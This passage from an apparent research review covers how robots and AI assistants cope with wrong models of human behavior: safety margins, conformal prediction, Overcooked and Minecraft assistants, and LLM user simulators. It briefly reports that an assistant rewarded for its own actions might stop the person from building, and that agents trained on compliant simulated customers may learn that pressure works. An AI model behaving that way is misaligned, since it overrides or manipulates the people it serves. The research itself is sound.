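*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes the confidence estimate much faster by using a graphics processor to simulate 8,192 copies of a person at once. Each copy has its own goal and β, drawn from the robot's current beliefs. A ten-step prediction takes 8 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a simple version on an ordinary processor. The robot could therefore move at up to 1.1 m/s among real people, and it predicted the movements of five people about 11 times a second.

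Even with faster computation, the robot has to observe how people move before it can correct its predictions. Lu and colleagues still saw near-misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and in the human model. They also noticed that people often adjusted to the robot, which the model leaves out. With several people in the room, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. To fix this, the researchers excluded fast movement from the predictions for anyone standing still. This makes the robot more useful but slower to anticipate someone who suddenly sets off. Their planner also tolerated a predicted risk of up to 10% at any moment, compared with 1% for Fisac and colleagues, and had no bound on tracking error.

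*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tests late inference more directly, again using the pedestrian and the Segway with nine possible destinations. The simulated pedestrian is an adversary trained to cause a collision. It learned to move ambiguously, so the car's beliefs stayed close to even and the car couldn't determine in time which movements to guard against.

In 475 of 20,000 runs, the car's inference failed, meaning that the pedestrian did something outside the range the car was guarding against. Of those 475 runs, 338 (71%) were unsafe, compared with 100 (0.5%) of the other 19,525. Most of the danger therefore came from wrong or late inference, not from how the car used its beliefs.

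An exact tube is impractical to compute with 18 variables, so a neural network has to approximate it, and guarding against every action is no longer a simple alternative. In 1,000 trials, a network that ignored beliefs and guarded against every action kept the car safe in only 77.7% of trials, and the car finished its task in 37.6%. With a network that used beliefs, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and finished its task in 99.8%. Guarding against every action never failed in *Deception Game*, but there the researchers could compute the worst case accurately on a grid.

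Hu's remedy is a separate classifier that examines the situation at the start of an encounter and rejects it if the car's inference looks likely to fail. It rejected 4.67% of test cases. In the situations that remained, 107 of 20,000 runs were unsafe, and a statistical test certified that at least 99.21% of such runs are safe, compared with 97.34% without the classifier. Inference had still failed in 101 of the 107 unsafe runs, so the classifier removes many of these failures but not all.

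If a situation is rejected, the car switches to a more cautious filter that is certified for that situation, if it has one, or refuses to proceed. For assisted driving, Hu suggests handing control back to the human driver. That works only if the driver has time to take over and understands the situation better than the car does. Google's test driver, for example, had expected the bus to yield, just as the car had.

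The 99.21% figure also applies only to encounters with this one simulated pedestrian. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, which is plausible because few pedestrians try to get hit. But someone on an electric scooter, who moves like neither a pedestrian nor a Segway rider, could mislead the car's inference without meaning to.

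## Safety margins for people who depart from the prediction

A robot can keep clear of a person without predicting exactly what they will do, by leaving room for a range of movements. It is then safe as long as the person stays within that range. The range can come from the limits of the human body, from rules of reasonable conduct, or from records of how far people strayed from earlier predictions. A wider range makes the robot safer but slower.

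### Guarding against everything a person could do

The most cautious robot avoids every place the person could reach. If someone can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, these places form a disk with a radius of 2 m after one second and 6 m after three. A robot that stays outside the growing disk can't hit the person, however wrong it is about their goal, their rationality or their willingness to give way, because the disk doesn't depend on any of these. The guarantee also holds when people react to the robot, since the disk includes everywhere a reaction could take them. The only assumption about the person is their top speed, so a robot that assumes 2 m/s has no guarantee against hitting a cyclist, who can move faster.

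In a crowd, this caution leaves the robot almost nowhere to go. Suppose people stand at random in a station hall, with one person for every 10 m². After one second, their disks cover about 72% of the floor, and after two seconds, more than 99%. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that cannot make any progress toward its goal as frozen. Safety definitions often count a stationary robot as safe, but a robot that freezes in a doorway obstructs people.

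Fan and colleagues free a frozen robot with a learned policy that accounts for how people and the robot coordinate. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk and steers the robot around zones where it could get stuck, which reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. Both methods let the robot make progress by relying on assumptions about how people will behave, so they also bring back the risk that those assumptions are wrong.

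### Leaving out unlikely actions

A compromise is to guard against everything a person is at all likely to do. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) use a probabilistic human model only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones. The robot treats a human action as possible if its probability density, given the robot's current beliefs, is at least a threshold δ. It then avoids every place the person could reach through these actions, regardless of how probable each one is.

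In one example, the robot predicts that a person is walking to one of two goals, but the person is heading for a point between them. The model spreads the person's direction around each goal in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the goals lie 45 degrees to the left and right, walking straight ahead has a density of 0.31 per radian whichever goal the robot favors, so a robot with δ = 0.2 allows for it.

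An ordinary Bayesian prediction fails here because it multiplies probabilities over time. Under either goal, one step straight ahead is 0.61 times as likely as a step toward the goal. If the directions stay the same, ten such steps are about 150 times less likely than ten steps toward the goal, so the robot treats the area straight ahead as nearly empty. In Bansal and colleagues' example, the robot using the Bayesian prediction collided with the person, while the robot using the restricted set got past safely.

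The human model can therefore be wrong about how likely each action is, as long as it is right about which actions pass the threshold δ. The person must also never take an action below the threshold, such as turning back suddenly to pick up dropped keys. A very low δ makes the robot freeze again, while a high one excludes ordinary behavior.

The same calculation can show how long a robot should stay cautious. In another example, the robot starts out 90% sure that a person moves at random, when in fact they walk nearly straight. Depending on the person's exact steps, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth. It can guard against both possibilities until 11.2 seconds have passed.

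### Rules of reasonable conduct

On a road, even the most cautious car can't rule out a collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway has no way to stop the cars around it from hitting it, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, remark that avoiding such situations would mean staying in the parking lot. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has a narrower aim. The car should never cause an accident, and it should be able to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS turns five rules into mathematics:

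- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

For the first rule, the safe gap behind another car is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b_r, while the front car never brakes harder than b_f. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the front car needs.

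The proof is by induction. A gap that becomes unsafe was safe just before, so it is still large enough for the rear car to brake without a collision. The rear car keeps braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument then applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

The rear car's response time and braking ability can be known, but b_f is an assumption about another driver. The table shows the effect of this assumption when both cars drive at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s² and b_r is 4 m/s². The last column assumes a lane full of 4.5 m long cars that keep exactly this gap.

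| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,970 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 1,030 |

If a car keeps a gap of 32 m and the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. A rear car that does only what the rule requires could hit the car ahead at about 8 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such limits, which would make b_f a public decision about what drivers may expect of each other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check that cars following the model avoid collisions along the direction of travel. This confirms the mathematics, but not that human drivers stay within the limits.

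### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from data. In the earlier example, the safety radius was the 95th smallest of 99 pedestrians' deviations. Its 95% guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that all orderings of those 99 deviations and the next pedestrian's are equally likely. The next pedestrian's deviation is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls within the radius if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95/100.

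With n recorded errors and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 recorded errors, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of errors. The predictor can be poor, since larger errors lead to a larger margin, and the method requires no assumptions about the pedestrians' goals.

The 95%, however, is an average over the sets of recordings that the engineers might collect and over different kinds of people. About one in 40 sets of 99 recordings gives a radius that covers fewer than 90% of people. And if a tenth of people are runners and the rest are walkers, a radius that covers 99% of the walkers but only 59% of the runners still has 95% coverage.

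Safety margins based on data can be much smaller than margins based on fixed assumptions about human speed. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares the two for people working near a robot arm. The data-based margins, called conformal regions, had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than regions based on ISO 13855, an international safety standard, and people left the conformal regions in about one prediction in 6,000. But the test combined existing recordings of people with a prerecorded robot motion, so the people could not react to the robot.

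### When the robot's plan changes how people move

Exchangeability fails if the robot's new plan makes people move differently, as when a car calibrated at low speed starts to approach faster. The loss of coverage depends on how much their behavior changes. Total variation measures this as the largest change in the probability of any event. "The pedestrian stays within the radius" is one such event, so its probability can't fall by more than the total variation. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, write this as

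coverage ≥ 1 − α − total variation.

If the distribution of people's behavior shifts by 0.10, assured coverage falls from 95% to 85%, and up to three times as many people may leave the radius. Recalculating the radius from the old recordings with a smaller α can't raise assured coverage above 90%, even as α approaches zero, because the recordings contain no information about what the other 10% of people will now do.

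The real loss may be smaller. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that it depends on the change in the prediction errors, not in the behavior itself. If people hurry in front of a fast car and the predictor expects them to, the margin may still work. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a generally tighter bound that depends only on how much the probability of an error below any given size changes. But engineers need to estimate the shift to use either bound, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the probability densities. When the plan is new, engineers also have no recordings of how people respond to it.

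Mahrous and Di Pietro also ask when repeated recalibration can solve the problem. They study predictors that influence what they predict, such as a credit score used to decide who gets a loan, which affects who later defaults. L is an upper bound on how far the distribution shifts per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, a method can guarantee coverage in every such setting only if it is allowed to fall back on a prediction that excludes nothing, which for a robot would mean freezing. If L is below 1, the data required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much. The theory is not specific to robots, and nobody has measured L for pedestrians in front of a car.

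### Margins that adapt to reactions

One response is to adjust the margin continuously. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that enlarges the margin after each miss and shrinks it slightly after each success. With an allowed miss rate of 5% and a step size of 10 cm, for example, the margin grows by 9.5 cm after a miss and shrinks by 0.5 cm after a success, so it settles where one prediction in 20 misses. The researchers trained a robot to stay out of these margins in simulated crowds. It collided in 2.9% of trips, compared with 7.3% for a similar robot without the margins, but its trips took 36% longer.

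Adaptive methods generally guarantee only the long-run miss rate, as in *CoCoNav* (2026). A robot could meet a 5% target even if its margin failed every time someone stepped in front of it, as long as this happened in fewer than 5% of its predictions. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* aims for a guarantee at each time step, with a margin that depends on the current situation. But the risk can still add up over a trip, as with the quadcopter's 1% limit.

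In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) have a robot simulate how people would react to its plan, set margins from the simulated errors, and then plan again. They compared this method with a fixed margin and an adaptive one in 100 simulated crowds of ten people. Coverage was 93%, compared with 85% for the fixed margin and 91% for the adaptive one. But the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 runs, compared with 99 for the fixed margin and 98 for the adaptive one, so the better coverage didn't make it measurably safer.

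The guarantee is also weak. It applies only if the plan and the simulated reactions stop changing, and the chance of avoiding everyone is then at least 1 − αNT, for N people and T time steps. With α = 0.05, ten people and five steps, this lower bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. The same formula also controlled the people in the robot's simulator and those in the test, so the robot never met anyone its simulator didn't describe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already warned that a simulator can be accurate for one driving policy and wrong for the next, because the new policy may confuse people in ways the simulator leaves out.

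Recalibrating on actual reactions to each new plan avoids this dependence on a simulator. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) run the robot with its current margin, record what happens, compute a new margin and repeat until the margin stops changing. They tested the method on simulated vehicles. In the table, a miss means a vehicle left its predicted region, and success means the robot reached its goal in time without a collision.

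| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Misses (limit 15%) | Success | Collisions, three vehicles | Misses (limit 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with a retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

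The margin calibrated once was too large with two vehicles, which sometimes left them deadlocked, and far too small with three. So engineers can't assume that ignoring reactions errs on the safe side. Most of the 40.4% of misses didn't lead to collisions, because a vehicle can leave its predicted region without coming near the robot. The first test had 200 runs, so its last three rows differ by at most three crashes.

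Recalibration converges if the combined effect of people's reactions and the resulting changes in the margin is weak enough. When Binny and Dixit ran the simpler version longer with three vehicles, its margin started to change again. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, note that such iterative calibration also doesn't guarantee coverage after each update, so the robot may be unsafe before it reaches a safe margin.

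Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues close this gap by adding room for the reaction to the next plan before the robot carries it out. Let r be the current radius and q the radius that the latest recordings call for. The next radius r′ is the smallest one that satisfies

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much people's paths can change for each meter of change in the radius. If r = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 m. The robot moves toward the smaller margin in steps, and each step is small enough for the guarantee to carry over.

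In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with a coverage target of 90%, margins calibrated only once lost almost all their coverage. Margins recalibrated without the extra room also lost almost all their coverage in the early rounds. The full method maintained 90% coverage while the radius shrank to 0.78 m. But the pedestrian was programmed to move away from the car, so leaving the margin wasn't necessarily dangerous. In a second test, with drones that had learned to avoid each other, there were no collisions with any method.

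The method needs a first radius that is known to be safe, which can come from a worst-case bound. The pedestrian test used 1,000 runs per round. The method's most doubtful assumption is κ, which is itself a model of human behavior. It implies that a small change in the robot's plan only slightly changes where people go. But a pedestrian at the curb either waits or crosses, and a slightly slower car may change that decision and put them several meters from where they would have been. Covering such people takes a very large κ, and once κ reaches 1, the rule can no longer enlarge a radius that is too small.

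### What each approach assumes and how it fails

| Approach | Assumption about people | Cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible action | They stay within physical limits | Freezing in crowds | The robot stops and gets in the way |
| Likely actions only | They do nothing below the threshold | Wider detours | Someone does something the robot had excluded |
| RSS | They stay within agreed limits | Longer gaps and less traffic | A collision that counts as the other driver's fault |
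| Margin calibrated once | They resemble the recorded people and don't react to a new plan | Enough recordings | More misses than the stated rate |
| Adaptive margin | None, for the long-run average | Slower trips | Misses cluster at dangerous moments |
| Repeated recalibration | Their reactions settle down | New recordings for every plan | The margin keeps changing |
| Recalibration with extra room | Their reactions have a known limit | Many runs with an oversized margin | Someone reacts more strongly than the limit allows |

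People notice a frozen robot at once, but a drop in a safety margin's coverage from 95% to 85% is hard to detect. At 85%, engineers should expect three misses among 20 people, but a margin that still covers 95% would produce three or more about 8% of the time. The evidence would be convincing after 15 misses among 100 people, but by then 15 people would have been somewhere the robot had treated as clear. A margin with 95% coverage would produce that many misses less than once in 1,000 tries.

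## Testing AI systems with people their models did not anticipate

Theorems about incorrect models of human behavior cover only the errors that someone has described mathematically. To find out how other errors affect a system, researchers test it with real or simulated people who don't match its model.

### From simulated people to live studies

The least realistic tests use simulated people with an adjustable bias. Researchers know exactly what each simulated person wants, so they can measure the AI's error exactly. They can also gradually increase a bias, such as impatience, while keeping everything else fixed. Hong and colleagues did both in their Lunar Lander experiments, using simulated pilots who misjudged their engines. But these simulations include only the biases that someone thought to program.

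In a cross-play test, researchers train an AI with one human model and evaluate it with another, as Malik and colleagues did in their cooking task. If the AI does well only with its training partner, it has probably learned that partner's habits instead of how to cooperate in general. Cross-play can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If none of the simulated people ever gets tired, an AI can do well with every one of them and still fail with a tired person.

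Recordings of real people, such as those in Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter tests, contain behavior that nobody programmed, but the recorded people can't react to the robot being tested. This limitation can make a robot look more dangerous than it is, because a real pedestrian might have stepped aside, or safer than it is, because a recorded driver is never confused by what the tested car does.

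Researchers can also search for behavior that breaks the system, by hand or by training an adversary such as Hu's simulated pedestrian. This can uncover failures too rare to affect an average. It doesn't show how often real people behave that way, and researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

Only live studies show how people respond to the AI itself, but they are expensive, so they are usually small. If one person in 100 behaves in a way that breaks the system, a study with 16 participants has an 85% chance of including no such person. A study needs 299 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Some people are also hard to include safely. Tian and colleagues could simulate a distracted driver, but nobody should recruit one for a test on a public road.

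### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

AI systems have become very strong at games such as Go by playing against copies of themselves. Such a system wins more easily when an opponent plays worse than expected, but a partner's mistake can ruin its plan. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI expects to earn 3 and earns 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects to earn 8 but earns only 1 if the human makes a mistake.

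The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, divided the recordings in two, and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. One model was available as a training partner, and the other stood in for real people in the tests.

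AIs trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with the stand-in. An AI trained with the first imitator did far better with the stand-in, although the two imitators weren't identical. An approximate human model was less useful to an AI that planned its moves by search, which did well with an exact model of the stand-in but got stuck in loops when it used the first imitator as its model. To keep the planning manageable, the researchers had made both imitators fully predictable, which probably left the planner unprepared for any move its model didn't predict.

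Sixty people then played with one AI each. The AI trained with the imitator did better than those trained with other AIs in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in the simulations, and Carroll, Shah and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In one kitchen, AIs trained with copies of themselves always carried the soup along the same path, even if someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. The imitator couldn't learn this, so the simulation exaggerated how badly these AIs would do with people. The live scores may in turn overstate how well these AIs would do with someone new, who won't yet know to move.

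Average scores can hide rare failures. In software engineering, programmers write unit tests, which check whether a piece of code handles particular inputs correctly. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, applied this idea to Overcooked. They looked for unusual partner behavior and unusual situations in the kitchen, then wrote tests of whether the AI responded reasonably. A hypothetical test might have the partner stand idle in front of the only free pot. They used these tests to evaluate three proposals for making AIs more robust. They also point out that people often change their behavior once a system is in use, so good results on earlier human data aren't enough.

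Carroll, Shah and colleagues suggested training an AI with many human models. These models don't each have to be accurate if together they cover the range of human behavior, but that range is hard to know. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that has both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. A popular method trains an AI with a varied pool of partners, but they all try to maximize the score, so they all make onion soup. When the resulting AI meets a person who dislikes onions, it spoils their tomato soup. The paper argues that the pool should include partners with preferences that the game doesn't reward.

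Other researchers have deliberately varied the conventions that an AI's training partners follow. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four AIs with 25 people. Only the AI trained this way scored above the average that people reached with an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens during training, and its AI did better than earlier ones. The evaluation combined cross-play, imitators of people and a live study in which 73 participants each played with six AIs. But the cross-play used the same five kitchens that researchers had used in 2019, and the live games used two of them.

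### Eight human models in Minecraft

Both cooks in the original Overcooked study knew the goal, whereas the AI in an assistance game has to infer it. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this kind of inference on a much larger scale with AssistanceZero, their method for training an assistant in Minecraft. The person and the assistant build a house, but only the person can see the blueprint. They build in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

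An assistant trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. With a simulated partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the partner placed or broke from 200 to 158.

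Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight human models. Two maximized reward, one trained with PPO in a way that approximates Boltzmann rationality and the other with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate people from recordings of them building alone, with a helper, or both. The last three, called piKL, combined these imitators with planning to find rewarding actions while favoring those a person was likely to take.

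The researchers measured prediction accuracy by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took. Lower values mean better predictions. The table shows both reward maximizers and, for the other two types, the versions that learned from all the recordings.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
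|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximizer (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15% for the person's action, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000. Guessing uniformly among the game's 20,000 or so actions would have scored about 10, so the nearly Boltzmann-rational model did worse than that. The imitators predicted single actions well but built slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The piKL models built at about the speed of real people, partly because the researchers used human building speed as one criterion for setting the balance between imitation and planning.

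In the cross-play test, eight assistants, each trained with a different human model, played 100 games with each of the eight models. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward maximizers did worst. The imitator with the lowest cross-entropy didn't produce the best assistant, which fits Milli and Dragan's finding that a model can predict people better and still be less useful for inferring what they want. However, the test favored assistants trained with piKL, because six of the eight test partners were piKL models or the imitators they were built from. All six had learned from the same 18 sessions with five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before.

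The live study was a more independent check. Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant fine-tuned to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others that were wrong in the same way.

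A human model based on five people was good enough for an assistant to help 16 others. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because an average rating can hide a rare serious error, and a misplaced Minecraft block is easy to remove. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the PPO assistant only for its own actions, which made it slightly more helpful. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

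### Language models that play the user

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their approach to chatbots, with a language model playing the human. Developers already use such simulated users to train and test AI agents. In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent succeeds if it makes the right changes in the company's database.

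Several studies compared simulated users with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with 483 recorded human conversations. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent for household-style robots on 50 tasks, once with a human user and once with a simulated one.

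| Test | Agent's success with people | Agent's success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues | 63.6% | Higher with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, hardest tasks, US participants | 30.8% | 0% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, moderately difficult tasks, US participants | 39.0% | 60% |
| Kantharuban and Mueller | 61% | 5 to 54 percentage points away, depending on the simulator |
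| *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* | 54% | 58% |

Simulated users usually make agents look better than they are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulators cooperate too readily and give too much information at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. An agent tested only with such simulators rarely encounters vague or irritated customers.

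The hardest tasks in the table seem to show the opposite, but part of that gap is probably a selection effect. Seshadri and colleagues classified tasks as hardest if the agent failed all five runs with a simulated user. An agent that normally succeeds 20% of the time will fail all five runs 33% of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Selection doesn't readily explain the gap on the moderately difficult tasks. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks with the same simulator, so repeating the runs would be more likely to raise the 60% than to lower it to 39%.

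A low score doesn't show that a simulator is realistic either. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants score substantially lower when the simulator is a language model trained on real users' messages, because it exposes weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four specialized simulators, including one of this kind, and attributed the agent's lower success to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions.

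Making a simulator sound more human can also make it less useful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to reveal information gradually, show frustration and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the average gap between its success rates and people's grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Kantharuban and Mueller found that, with one language model, adding realistic personas made conversations much harder to tell from human ones but raised the error in the agent's success rate from 21 to 34 points.

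The robot experiment shows that users can behave very differently without changing the outcome much. The human's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's 30.2. The agent still succeeded in 27 tasks with the human and 29 with the simulator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It mainly needed to identify which object the user meant, and a few words were usually enough for that.

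In most of these comparisons, the real people were also acting out assigned roles. This is a weakness because someone told to return a purchase won't decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut off the transcripts of 374 of these conversations at several points, had a simulator write the customer's next message each time, and compared it with the real one.

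The simulator was accurate for customers who later paid, but it made non-buyers seem too interested. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, but their simulated versions resisted in only 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced its average error fivefold, but made buyers seem too reluctant. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, while real ones did so 45% of the time. An agent trained on these simulated customers could therefore learn that pressure works much better than it does. The study covers a single service, and a language model classified the messages, though the result held when Chen used a different model.

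Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how training with a poor simulation of users affects an assistant. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and asked 283 people to compare the results. When the simulator was a language model told to play a user, training brought no clear benefit, and people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. That figure rose to 58% when the simulator had learned from real users' messages.

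Cross-play revealed the same problem. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the simulator based on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing models. Cross-play can therefore provide a warning with little effort before a live study, at least if one of the test partners is built from real human data.

Developers also need a way to tell whether a simulator is good enough. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or changing the user's goal. They then checked whether existing evaluation methods gave the faulty users lower scores. Of four sets of methods, two detected six faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed a simulated user who favored a particular agent, although this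 bias changed how the agents ranked. Some overall scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work.

### The choice of people to test

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also developed their own evaluation, which detected all ten faults. But they had chosen the faults themselves, so this result doesn't show how well the evaluation would detect a fault they hadn't thought of. Every test in this section has the same limit, because someone decides which people to simulate, record or recruit based on assumptions about who will use the system and how.

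The choice of participants can change the result even when they are all real people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If one user in ten is from the second group and the rest are from the first, the agent's overall success rate is 49.5%. If half are from each, it is 45.0%. Recruiting more people in the same proportions makes either figure more precise, but it doesn't show what the proportions will be among the agent's actual users.

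Developers can avoid choosing proportions by reporting the result for the group the system serves worst. They still have to decide which groups to compare. The 39.4% was an average that included speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, with whom the agent succeeded 33.4% of the time.
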